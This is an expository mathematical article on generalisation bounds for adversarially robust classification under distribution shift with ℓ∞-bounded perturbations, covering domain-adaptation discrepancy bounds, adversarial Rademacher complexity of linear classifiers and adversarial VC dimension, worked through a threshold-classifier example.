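# Generalisation bounds for adversarially robust learning under distribution shift, with perturbations in an ℓ∞ ball

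## The setting: source, target and an ℓ∞ ball around every input

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" to a photograph. Learning algorithms choose a classifier by fitting it to labelled examples, and statistical learning theory explains when a good fit implies few errors on later inputs. Its standard guarantees assume that later inputs follow the same distribution as the examples. This assumption fails under distribution shift, where later inputs follow a different distribution, and also when an adversary changes each input a little to cause as many errors as possible. A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits a classifier's future error by quantities such as its error on the training sample, the sample size and the richness of the class of functions from which the algorithm chose. Bounds for adversarially robust learning under distribution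 shift have to cover both the shift and the adversary. They mostly extend older bounds for distribution shift alone, so those come first.

### Source, target and robust risk

The *source* $S$ is the distribution that supplies labelled training data, and the *target* $T$ is the distribution on which the classifier has to perform. Each has a labelling function, $f_S$ or $f_T$, that gives the correct label of an input. In *unsupervised domain adaptation* the learner has labelled inputs from the source and only unlabelled inputs from the target. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has to label photographs of objects when all its labelled examples are hand drawings.

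For two functions $h$ and $g$ with values 0 and 1, let

$$R_T(h,g)=\Pr_{x\sim T}\,[\,h(x)\neq g(x)\,]$$

be the probability that they disagree on a target input. The *clean risk* of a classifier $h$ on the target is its disagreement with the truth, $R_T(h)=R_T(h,f_T)$. The source versions $R_S(h,g)$ and $R_S(h)$ work the same way.

The adversary may replace an input $x$ by any point of the ball

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le \varepsilon\}.$$

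The symbol ℓ∞ stands for the norm that measures a vector by its largest coordinate in absolute value, and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. In two dimensions this "ball" is a square with side $2\varepsilon$, and in $d$ dimensions it is a cube. The adversary can spend the whole budget on every coordinate at once, so the longest perturbation has ordinary Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The *robust risk* is the probability that some point of the ball receives a label other than that of the original input:

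$$\tilde R_T(h)=\Pr_{x\sim T}\,[\,\exists\, x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq f_T(x)\,].$$

Since $x$ itself lies in the ball, the robust risk is never below the clean risk.

In image classification, pixel intensities are integers from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to $[0,1]$. The usual $\varepsilon$ on this scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows every colour channel of every pixel to change by up to eight intensity levels in either direction. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks models at this $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes this ranking as the leaderboard's most commonly reported task. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a perturbation within this limit can have a Euclidean length of up to about 1.74.

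The usual way to lower robust risk is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the model and $L$ is the training loss. For each training input, projected gradient descent looks for the worst perturbation: it moves every coordinate by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The model then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed input with the original label $y$.

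For a neural network, the inner maximum is a hard, non-concave problem. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse points, but it does not prove that none exist. The theory assumes the exact maximum, whereas an attack can only show that some bad points exist, so a robust error measured by attack is a lower estimate. An upper bound with that estimate on its right-hand side is no longer a strict guarantee. A more basic obstacle is that the formula needs the label $y$, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, rules out direct adversarial training on a target without labels.

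### A running example on the unit interval

Let the source and target distributions both be uniform on $[0,1]$. The true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The class $H$ consists of the threshold classifiers $h_t$, where $h_t(x)=1$ exactly when $x\ge t$, and the perturbation budget is $\varepsilon=0.05$.

The true threshold $h_{0.5}$ has clean risk 0 but robust risk 0.10. The adversary can move an input at 0.47, whose label is 0, to 0.51, where the classifier outputs 1. It can cause such an error for exactly the inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, and this interval has probability 0.10 under the uniform distribution.

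No other threshold has lower robust risk. For any $t$ between 0.45 and 0.55, the adversary succeeds on the inputs from $t-0.05$ to $t+0.05$, again an interval of length 0.10. Outside that range of $t$, the robust risk rises. Robust risk alone therefore does not distinguish the threshold 0.5 from 0.53, although $h_{0.53}$ has clean risk 0.03.

The source and target distributions are deliberately identical, so there is no shift. If a source-to-target bound gives more than 0.10 for the true threshold, the excess comes from how the bound treats the perturbation, from slack in the proof, or from finite samples.

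### Two definitions of robust error

The classifier agrees with the truth everywhere but has a robust risk of 0.10, because the definition keeps the label of the original input after the perturbation. Suppose the adversary moves 0.47 to 0.51. The classifier correctly gives 0.51 the label 1, but this counts as an error because its answer is compared with the label at 0.47.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare this *constant-in-the-ball* risk with an *exact-in-the-ball* risk, which evaluates the reference function at the perturbed point as well:

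$$\text{constant: } \Pr_x[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq f(x)],\qquad \text{exact: } \Pr_x[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq f(x')].$$

Under the exact definition, the true threshold has risk 0. The threshold $h_{0.53}$ disagrees with it between 0.50 and 0.53. The adversary can reach that strip from any input between 0.45 and 0.58, so the exact risk is 0.13. Even an arbitrarily thin strip of disagreement gives an exact risk of a little over 0.10, so the exact risk jumps as soon as the threshold leaves 0.5, whereas the constant risk is flat there.

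The two definitions agree if no input that occurs lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition truth proximity. They also discuss a definition that compares $h(x')$ with $h(x)$ rather than with a true label. It matches the exact definition only if the classifier is also right on every unperturbed input. Truth proximity is plausible for photographs at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, since a person sees the same object before and after the perturbation. In the running example it fails near 0.5, where the classes touch.

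When the true label changes within the ball, the constant-in-the-ball definition can assign the true function a higher risk than a classifier that ignores its input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an example with uniformly random bit strings and an adversary who may flip one bit. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when $k$ particular bits are all 1. The true function then has constant-in-the-ball risk $(k+1)/2^k$, while the function that always outputs 0 has risk $1/2^k$. For $k=3$, these are 1/2 and 1/8. The constant function has lower risk because the definition penalises any change of output within the ball, and its output never changes.

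The exact definition needs the true label at points outside the sample, which even a fully labelled data set does not supply. This is not a problem when the reference is another classifier from $H$, because we can evaluate both classifiers at any point. The exact definition also behaves like a distance between classifiers: it is symmetric, it gives zero for a classifier against itself, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove a triangle inequality for it. The constant definition is not symmetric. In the running example, it gives 0.55 for $h_{0.5}$ against the all-zero classifier and 0.50 with the two swapped.

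Both definitions can therefore appear in one bound. In *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023) use the constant version, which they call model-label risk, for the error to be controlled, and the exact version, which they call model-model risk, to compare domains. From here on, "robust risk" without qualification means the constant version.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

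A crude bound relates clean risk on two domains by adding the total variation (L1) distance between them, which compares the probabilities of all measurable sets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give such a bound in *A theory of learning from different domains*, but reject it because nobody can estimate that distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and most of those sets are irrelevant to the errors that classifiers in $H$ can make.

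Their replacement looks only at sets on which two classifiers in $H$ disagree. The *HΔH discrepancy* is

$$\mathrm{disc}(S,T)=\sup_{h,g\in H}\,|R_S(h,g)-R_T(h,g)|.$$

Ben-David and colleagues use the HΔH *divergence* $d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$, which is twice this number. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them. If the target were uniform on $[0.2,1.2]$, the thresholds at 0 and 0.2 would disagree on a fifth of source inputs and no target inputs, and the discrepancy would be 0.2.

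The other ingredient is the *ideal joint loss*, the smallest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\,[R_S(h)+R_T(h)].$$

Then for every $h$ in $H$

$$R_T(h)\;\le\; R_S(h)+\tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The proof needs only a triangle inequality. If two functions differ at a point, any third function must differ from at least one of them there. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. Then

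$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h^*)+R_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)\\
&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T),
\end{aligned}$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$. The second line exchanges the target for the source. It is allowed because $h$ and $h^*$ both belong to $H$, so the discrepancy covers this pair.

In the running example, the discrepancy and $\lambda$ are both 0, so the bound on clean risk reduces to $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)$, which holds with equality.

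A learner has samples, though, and must estimate the divergence. One way to do so is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs: the better it succeeds, the further apart the domains are. With $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension $d_{VC}$ (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), Ben-David and colleagues put the estimated divergence in the bound and add

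$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d_{VC}\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

after which the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. At $\delta=0.05$ the extra term is 0.55 for 1,000 inputs per domain, 0.19 for 10,000 and 0.07 for 100,000. This is a lot to pay for two identical distributions on a line. Part of it is avoidable: the underlying lemma has the factor 4 for the whole divergence, only half of which enters the bound, so a factor of 2 would do.

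### A general loss, and complexity over pairs

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace disagreement by a loss function $L$, which makes the theory available for regression too. Write $L_S(h,g)$ for the expected loss between $h$ and $g$ on the source. The discrepancy keeps its form,

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T)=\max_{h,g\in H}|L_S(h,g)-L_T(h,g)|,$$

and agrees with the earlier one when $L$ counts errors. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best classifiers in $H$ for each domain. If $L$ is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then

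$$L_T(h,f_T)\le L_T(h_T^*,f_T)+L_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T)+L_T(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

The theorem as printed takes the last term under the source distribution, but the proof gives it under the target, and Deng and colleagues restate it that way. The proof uses the triangle inequality to compare $h$ with $h_S^*$, $h_S^*$ with $h_T^*$, and $h_T^*$ with the true labels, and it changes domain in the first comparison. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most neural networks, is not symmetric, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

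Neither bound is always smaller. They differ most clearly when every classifier in $H$ is mediocre. Suppose $H$ contains a single classifier, with error 0.2, and source and target coincide. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.2, the correct value. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 0.6, because $\lambda$ adds the same error two more times. If the true labelling function belongs to $H$ and is the same on both domains, both approaches give the simpler result that source and target error differ by at most the discrepancy.

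What later work took from Mansour and colleagues is mainly their treatment of sampling. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class $F$ of functions on a sample $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(F)=\frac2m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\varphi\in F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\varphi(x_i)\Big|\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. If some function in $F$ lines up well with almost any pattern of coin tosses, the class can fit noise, and its averages on a sample are a poor guide to its averages on the population. (Other authors, Deng and colleagues among them, leave out the 2 and the absolute value, so constants in different papers are not directly comparable.)

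The discrepancy compares pairs of hypotheses, so the relevant class consists of pairs too: $L_H=\{x\mapsto L(h(x),g(x)) : h,g\in H\}$. For a loss of at most $M$, with $m$ source and $n$ target inputs, the results of Mansour and colleagues give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T)\le \mathrm{disc}_L(\hat S,\hat T)+\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(L_H)+\hat{\mathfrak R}_T(L_H)+3M\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\Big),$$

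where $\hat S$ and $\hat T$ are the two samples. For classification, the complexity of the pairs is at most four times that of $H$ itself, or twice with a sharper constant. Going from one hypothesis to two therefore costs only a constant factor.

### Terms that shrink with data and terms that do not

The complexity and square-root terms vanish as the samples grow, roughly like $\sqrt{\log m/m}$ for a class of finite dimension. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy.

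More data give a better estimate of the discrepancy but do not shrink it, because it is a fixed property of the two distributions and of $H$. The ideal joint loss $\lambda$ does not shrink either, and in unsupervised adaptation the learner cannot measure it, because it depends on target labels. Suppose that in the running example both distributions stay uniform but every target label is reversed. The discrepancy is still 0 and no unlabelled sample of any size would reveal the change, yet the true source threshold is now wrong on every target input. The ideal joint loss is 1, because every classifier's source and target errors sum to 1. Work on adaptation usually assumes that $\lambda$ is small, and all of its guarantees depend on that assumption.

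A richer hypothesis class can lower $\lambda$, but the supremum in the discrepancy is then taken over more pairs of hypotheses, and the complexity terms increase.

### Where a perturbation can enter

Extending the standard bound to robust risk on the target requires choosing which terms on the right-hand side account for the perturbation.

- The source risk can become robust, as in the bound of Deng and colleagues, and adversarial training on the source then lowers it directly. Wang and colleagues keep the clean source loss and put the perturbation elsewhere.

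- The discrepancy can measure disagreement at the worst point of each ball, with both hypotheses evaluated at that same point. This is the robust HΔH discrepancy of Deng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues instead leave the source inputs where they are, move only the target inputs, and take the worst perturbed target sample. The idea behind this is that an adversary who attacks $h$ turns the target into another distribution. That distribution depends on $h$, so a bound for all $h$ at once has to allow for every way of moving the points.

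- The ideal joint loss can become robust, which is expensive when classes touch. In the running example it rises from 0 to 0.20, because even the best threshold has robust risk 0.10 on each domain. This rise is not forced. If $h(x')\neq f(x)$, then for any $g$ either $h(x')\neq g(x)$ or $g(x)\neq f(x)$, and the last comparison involves no perturbed point. Running the proof of Ben-David and colleagues with this inequality keeps $\lambda$ clean and gives 0.10 for the true threshold, the correct value. The price is a discrepancy built on the constant-in-the-ball comparison, with its lack of symmetry.

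- The sampling terms can grow, because the functions whose averages the learner estimates now take their worst value over a ball. Wang and colleagues express this through the adversarial VC dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension when an adversary perturbs the points, and Deng and colleagues through an adversarial Rademacher complexity over pairs. More data still drive these terms to zero, but the number of examples needed may depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the input dimension, and that dependence already appears with a single hypothesis and a single domain.

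## One domain: how an ℓ∞ perturbation raises the complexity of a linear classifier

The dependence on dimension is easiest to see in linear classifiers, because the adversary's best perturbation has a simple formula. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, the score $\langle w,x\rangle$, and predicts its sign. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the *margin* $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves away from zero on the correct side.

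### The worst-case margin

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j$. Inside an ℓ∞ ball the adversary chooses every $\delta_j$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The most harmful choice is $\delta_j=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ in coordinate $j$. Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} y\langle w,x'\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

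where $\|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|$ is the ℓ1 norm. This is a case of norm duality. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in some norm can change a linear score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the *dual* norm of the weights, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so an adversary limited to Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ would lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

The loss of margin is the same for every input and depends only on the weights. For images of 28 by 28 pixels ($d=784$) and $\varepsilon=8/255$, a classifier with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere loses 0.031 of margin. A classifier with all 784 weights equal to 1/28 has the same Euclidean norm, but its ℓ1 norm is 28 and it loses 0.88.

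In the running example, the true threshold has score $x-0.5$ and weight 1. Its worst-case margin is $|x-0.5|-0.05$, which is negative on exactly the inputs that make up its robust risk of 0.10.

### From the margin to the Rademacher complexity

In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) use this identity to study why robust accuracy is so much lower on test data than on training data. They cite an adversarially trained deep residual network that reaches about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. Their main theorem concerns the class $F$ of linear functions whose weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$, where $\|w\|_p=(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$ and $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute weight.

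Let $\tilde F$ be the class of worst-case margins of these functions. In the convention without the factor 2 and the absolute value, its Rademacher complexity on $n$ examples is

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\Big[\sum_i\sigma_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big].$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the two parts can be bounded separately. The first part gives the clean complexity $\mathfrak R(F)$, because multiplying a fair random sign by a fixed label of ±1 gives another fair random sign.

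The second part depends on how large $\|w\|_1$ can be. Hölder's inequality gives $\|w\|_1\le d^{1/q}\|w\|_p$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, and equal weights attain it. When $\sum_i\sigma_i$ is negative, the second part is therefore at most $\varepsilon W d^{1/q}\,|\sum_i\sigma_i|$. When the sum is positive, the best choice is $w=0$, which contributes nothing. The average of $|\sum_i\sigma_i|$ is at most $\sqrt n$, and by symmetry the negative sums account for half of it. Hence

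$$\mathfrak R(\tilde F)\;\le\;\mathfrak R(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The theorem of Yin and colleagues has the constant 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives the sharper constant 1/2.

There is a matching lower bound:

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde F)\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\mathfrak R(F),\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

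Yin and colleagues leave $c$ as an unspecified constant between 0 and 1, and Awasthi and colleagues obtain $c=1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.35$. Their proof uses symmetry. Reversing all the coin tosses or replacing $w$ by $-w$ leaves the expectation unchanged, so the data term and the adversarial term can each appear with either sign. Averaging two versions in which the adversarial terms cancel gives $\mathfrak R(F)$ as a lower bound, and averaging two in which the data terms cancel gives the dimension-dependent term.

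This proof also avoids an error in the original one. Yin and colleagues replace the signs of $w$ by the signs of $\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and treat the result as an equality, although in general it is only an upper bound. For a single one-dimensional example very close to zero, this bound gives $\varepsilon W$, twice the true value. Their theorem still holds because it does not specify the value of $c$.

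For $d=784$, $n=7{,}438$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $W=1$, the dimension-dependent quantities are:

| Constraint on the weights | $d^{1/q}$ | Extra term, Yin and colleagues | Extra term, Awasthi and colleagues | Lower bound, Awasthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| $p=2$ | 28 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| $p=\infty$ | 784 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The last column bounds the whole adversarial complexity from below, including its clean part.

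### Why ℓ1 control removes the dimension

The quantity $\varepsilon d^{1/q}$ is the $q$-norm of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by $\varepsilon$. The clean complexity, $\mathfrak R(F)=\frac Wn\,\mathbb E\,\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|_q$, uses the same norm. For $p=2$, this complexity is at most $W/\sqrt n$ times the root-mean-square Euclidean length of the inputs, and in the version of Yin and colleagues the adversary adds $\varepsilon\sqrt d=0.88$ to that length. For $p=1$, the norm is ℓ∞, and the perturbation has size $\varepsilon$ whatever the dimension. If the absolute values of the weights sum to $W$, the perturbation reduces the margin by at most $\varepsilon W$, however many coordinates it changes.

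The classes in the table are not equally useful, though. The classifier with 784 weights of 1/28 belongs to the $p=2$ class with $W=1$, but it belongs to the $p=1$ class only if $W$ is at least 28, and at $W=28$ the extra term is again 0.010. ℓ1 control therefore reduces the extra term only when a few coordinates are enough to separate the labels.

To turn the complexity into a bound on robust risk, take the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above some $\gamma$, and linear in between. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the class satisfies

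$$\text{robust risk}\;\le\;\text{average ramp loss at the worst-case margin}+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R(\tilde F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.047. The perturbation adds at most 0.020 for $p=2$, using the constant of Yin and colleagues, and 0.57 for $p=\infty$.

The perturbation also affects the first term, because every training example loses $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ of its margin. For the classifier with equal weights this loss is 0.88, and more data does not reduce it. In the $p=2$ class, then, the lost margin can matter much more than the extra complexity.

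Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen images with exact worst-case perturbations, repeating this ten times for each setting. A stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test error. It also reduced the gap for a four-layer network trained on the full data set, but there they approximated the worst-case perturbations with a gradient attack because they could not compute them exactly.

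The other experiment used images resized to 196 and 3,136 pixels, with each image's Euclidean length kept fixed, and the gap grew with the dimension. This agrees with the theorem, but the resizing also made the adversary stronger relative to the image. Enlarging replaces a pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$, while $\varepsilon$ stays the same. A classifier that computes the same score needs four weights of half the original size, so its ℓ1 norm and its loss of margin both double. If pixel values kept their scale as the resolution rose, the Euclidean length of the images would grow like $\sqrt d$ too, and the ratio of the extra term to the clean one would stay constant.

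### Other perturbation norms and neural networks

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, independently derived a similar upper bound for linear classifiers, without the lower bound. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues covers perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ in any ℓr norm and replaces $d^{1/q}$ by

$$\max\big(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big).$$

The dependence on dimension disappears exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Bounding the ℓ2 norm of the weights is therefore enough against an ℓ2 adversary, but an ℓ∞ adversary requires a bound on their ℓ1 norm ($p=1$). The choice of norm for regularising the weights should therefore depend on the expected attack.

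The linear lower bound extends to neural networks. A pair of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) can reproduce a linear function, so a class of networks limited only by the spectral norms of its weight matrices contains a class of linear functions with bounded Euclidean norm. Yin and colleagues use this to prove that the adversarial complexity of the network class is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ times the bound on the product of the spectral norms. Under additional norm constraints, known upper bounds on the clean complexity grow only logarithmically with the dimension.

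Upper bounds for networks are harder to obtain because the worst perturbation no longer has a simple formula. Yin and colleagues, like Khim and Loh, replace the adversarial loss with a larger substitute loss that they can analyse. Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer, and the extra term in their bound does not depend explicitly on $d$ if the absolute first-layer weights have a bounded sum. Khim and Loh decompose the network into a tree. A bound on the substitute loss also holds for the true robust risk, but it is useful only if the substitute loss is small on the training data.

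Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial complexity of a one-hidden-layer network directly, but their bound includes a factor of $1+\sqrt{d(N+1)\log 36}$ for $N$ hidden units, which is about 534 when $d=784$ and $N=100$. For pixels in $[0,1]$, $p=1$ and all norm bounds equal to 1, the bound is 6.4 at $n=7{,}438$, while the network's outputs never exceed 1.03 in absolute value. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 30 million examples. They propose removing the dependence on dimension by counting the activation patterns of the hidden units under attack, but this approach requires $1<r<\infty$, which excludes the ℓ∞ adversary.

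### Lipschitz functions, transformers and unfolding networks

For some classes, the perturbation raises the complexity by at most a small constant factor. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ that are $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most $L$ times the Euclidean distance between two inputs. It proves that under squared loss the adversarial complexity of this class is at most twice the clean one. For each such $f$, the largest and smallest values of $f$ in the ball around $x$ are also $L$-Lipschitz functions of $x$. The worst squared loss is the larger of the losses of these two functions, and the complexity of the maximum of two classes is at most the sum of their complexities.

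The result is stated for Euclidean balls, but the proof only requires shifting two inputs by the same perturbation and comparing the outputs. It also works for an ℓ∞ ball, provided the functions are defined on the enlarged input space.

The factor of 2 is small because the clean class is already very hard to learn. For functions with small robust loss, More and colleagues bound the complexity by a term of order $(1+LD)\,n^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the diameter of the input space, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With $d=784$ and $n=7{,}438$, the factor $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.99, and halving it would take $2^{784}$ times as many examples (about $10^{236}$). Linear functions have a low enough clean complexity that the adversary's contribution is visible.

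*The Price of Robustness* (2026) raises another objection to Lipschitz arguments in classification. A function that outputs labels jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it assigns every input the same label. The paper instead uses a measure called class stability and assumes a finite hypothesis class. A Lipschitz bound can still apply to the score from which a classifier derives its label, as long as the loss depends continuously on the score.

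Two papers study adversarial generalisation in newer architectures. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) analyses clean and adversarial Rademacher complexity for transformers that perform regression from examples in their input, and its generalisation framework requires a bounded loss. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks, used mainly to reconstruct signals, whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. Both settings differ from classification, so neither paper's results bound the robust risk defined here without further work.

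### VC dimension with an adversary

The bounds so far rely on norms, while combinatorial bounds depend on the number of error patterns a class can produce. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) replace each classifier with a corrupted version that accounts for the adversary's choice, and define the *adversarial VC dimension* as the VC dimension of the corrupted class. The usual upper bounds on the number of examples then hold with this dimension in place of the ordinary VC dimension.

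A norm-bounded adversary provably leaves the VC dimension of linear classifiers with a constant term unchanged, at $d+1$. This does not contradict the factor $\sqrt d$ in the Rademacher bound for weights of bounded Euclidean norm, because the VC bound already depends on the input dimension before any attack. For images of 784 pixels, the VC dimension is 785. On clean data, the Rademacher bound avoids this dependence by using the size of the weights, but the ℓ∞ adversary reintroduces it.

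In the running example, the adversarial VC dimension stays at 1. As the threshold moves from left to right, the robust error on any labelled point changes at most once, so two points produce at most three of the four possible error patterns.

Cullina and colleagues also show that the adversarial VC dimension can be smaller or larger than the ordinary one. For example, it can shrink if the adversary can move any input anywhere, because every non-constant classifier then errs on every example and the class has at most three distinct patterns of error.

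The following construction shows how the adversarial VC dimension can exceed the ordinary one. Place $k$ inputs so far apart that their ε-balls do not overlap, and give them all the label 1. For every subset $A$ of these inputs, let $H$ contain a classifier $h_A$ that outputs 0 at one point in the ball of each input in $A$ and 1 everywhere else, with these points chosen so that no two classifiers output 0 at the same point. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two different classifiers that output 0 at the first point. But the adversary can make $h_A$ err on exactly the inputs in $A$, so every pattern of robust errors occurs and the adversarial VC dimension is at least $k$.

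### Learning with a predictor from outside the class

Adversarial training can fail on a class of VC dimension 1, however much data it gets. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that for some such class $H$ and some adversary, no *proper* learner (one that must output a member of $H$) succeeds, even when some member of $H$ has robust risk 0. This includes learners that minimise the robust training error, which is the idealised form of adversarial training.

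The construction above shows why. Take $2k$ inputs and keep only the classifiers $h_A$ for which $A$ contains exactly $k$ of them. Choose one such set $A^*$ at random, hide it from the learner, and draw examples uniformly from the $k$ inputs outside it, so that $h_{A^*}$ has robust risk 0. After $k/2$ examples, the learner must still choose $k$ inputs on which its classifier is vulnerable. It can avoid the inputs it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the others belong to $A^*$, so its robust risk is on average at least 1/3. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough. However, a majority vote of three different members of $H$ outputs 1 everywhere, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. This vote has robust risk 0 but is not in $H$.

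Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also proved that an *improper* learner, which may output such a combination, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension against every adversary. Their bound on the number of examples grows, up to logarithmic factors, with $d_{VC}\,d^*_{VC}$. The dual VC dimension $d^*_{VC}$ is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, and it can be as large as $2^{d_{VC}+1}-1$.

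Two preprints of 2026 removed this exponential factor independently of each other. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. If some member of $H$ has robust risk 0, the robust risk of the vote is of order $(d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat the general case without the logarithmic loss in Montasser's version. If $R^*$ is the smallest robust risk in $H$, their learner achieves

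$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a universal constant $C$. Up to this constant, ordinary learning has the same rate. In the running example, with $R^*=0.10$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $0.10+0.024\,C$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability 1/2, minimise the robust training error on what remains, and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers over all possible subsets. Suppose some member of $H$ has robust risk 0, and the vote trained without example $i$ misclassifies a perturbation $z_i$ of that example. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$, while every classifier trained with it is right there. An error at $z_i$ therefore implies that the classifier was trained without example $i$.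 If there were many such points, the random subsets would produce many different error patterns, but a class of finite VC dimension can produce relatively few. Counting these patterns shows that at most $60\,d_{VC}$ examples can fail in this way, for any sample size.

The number of training runs still depends on the dual VC dimension, $d^*_{VC}$. Montasser shows that $O(d^*_{VC}+\log(1/\delta))$ runs are enough when some classifier in the class has robust risk 0. Montasser also shows that, for some classes, no learner that relies on such runs can succeed with fewer than $d^*_{VC}$ of them, even with unlimited data. Each run must also minimise the robust training error exactly, which adversarial training of a neural network does only approximately.

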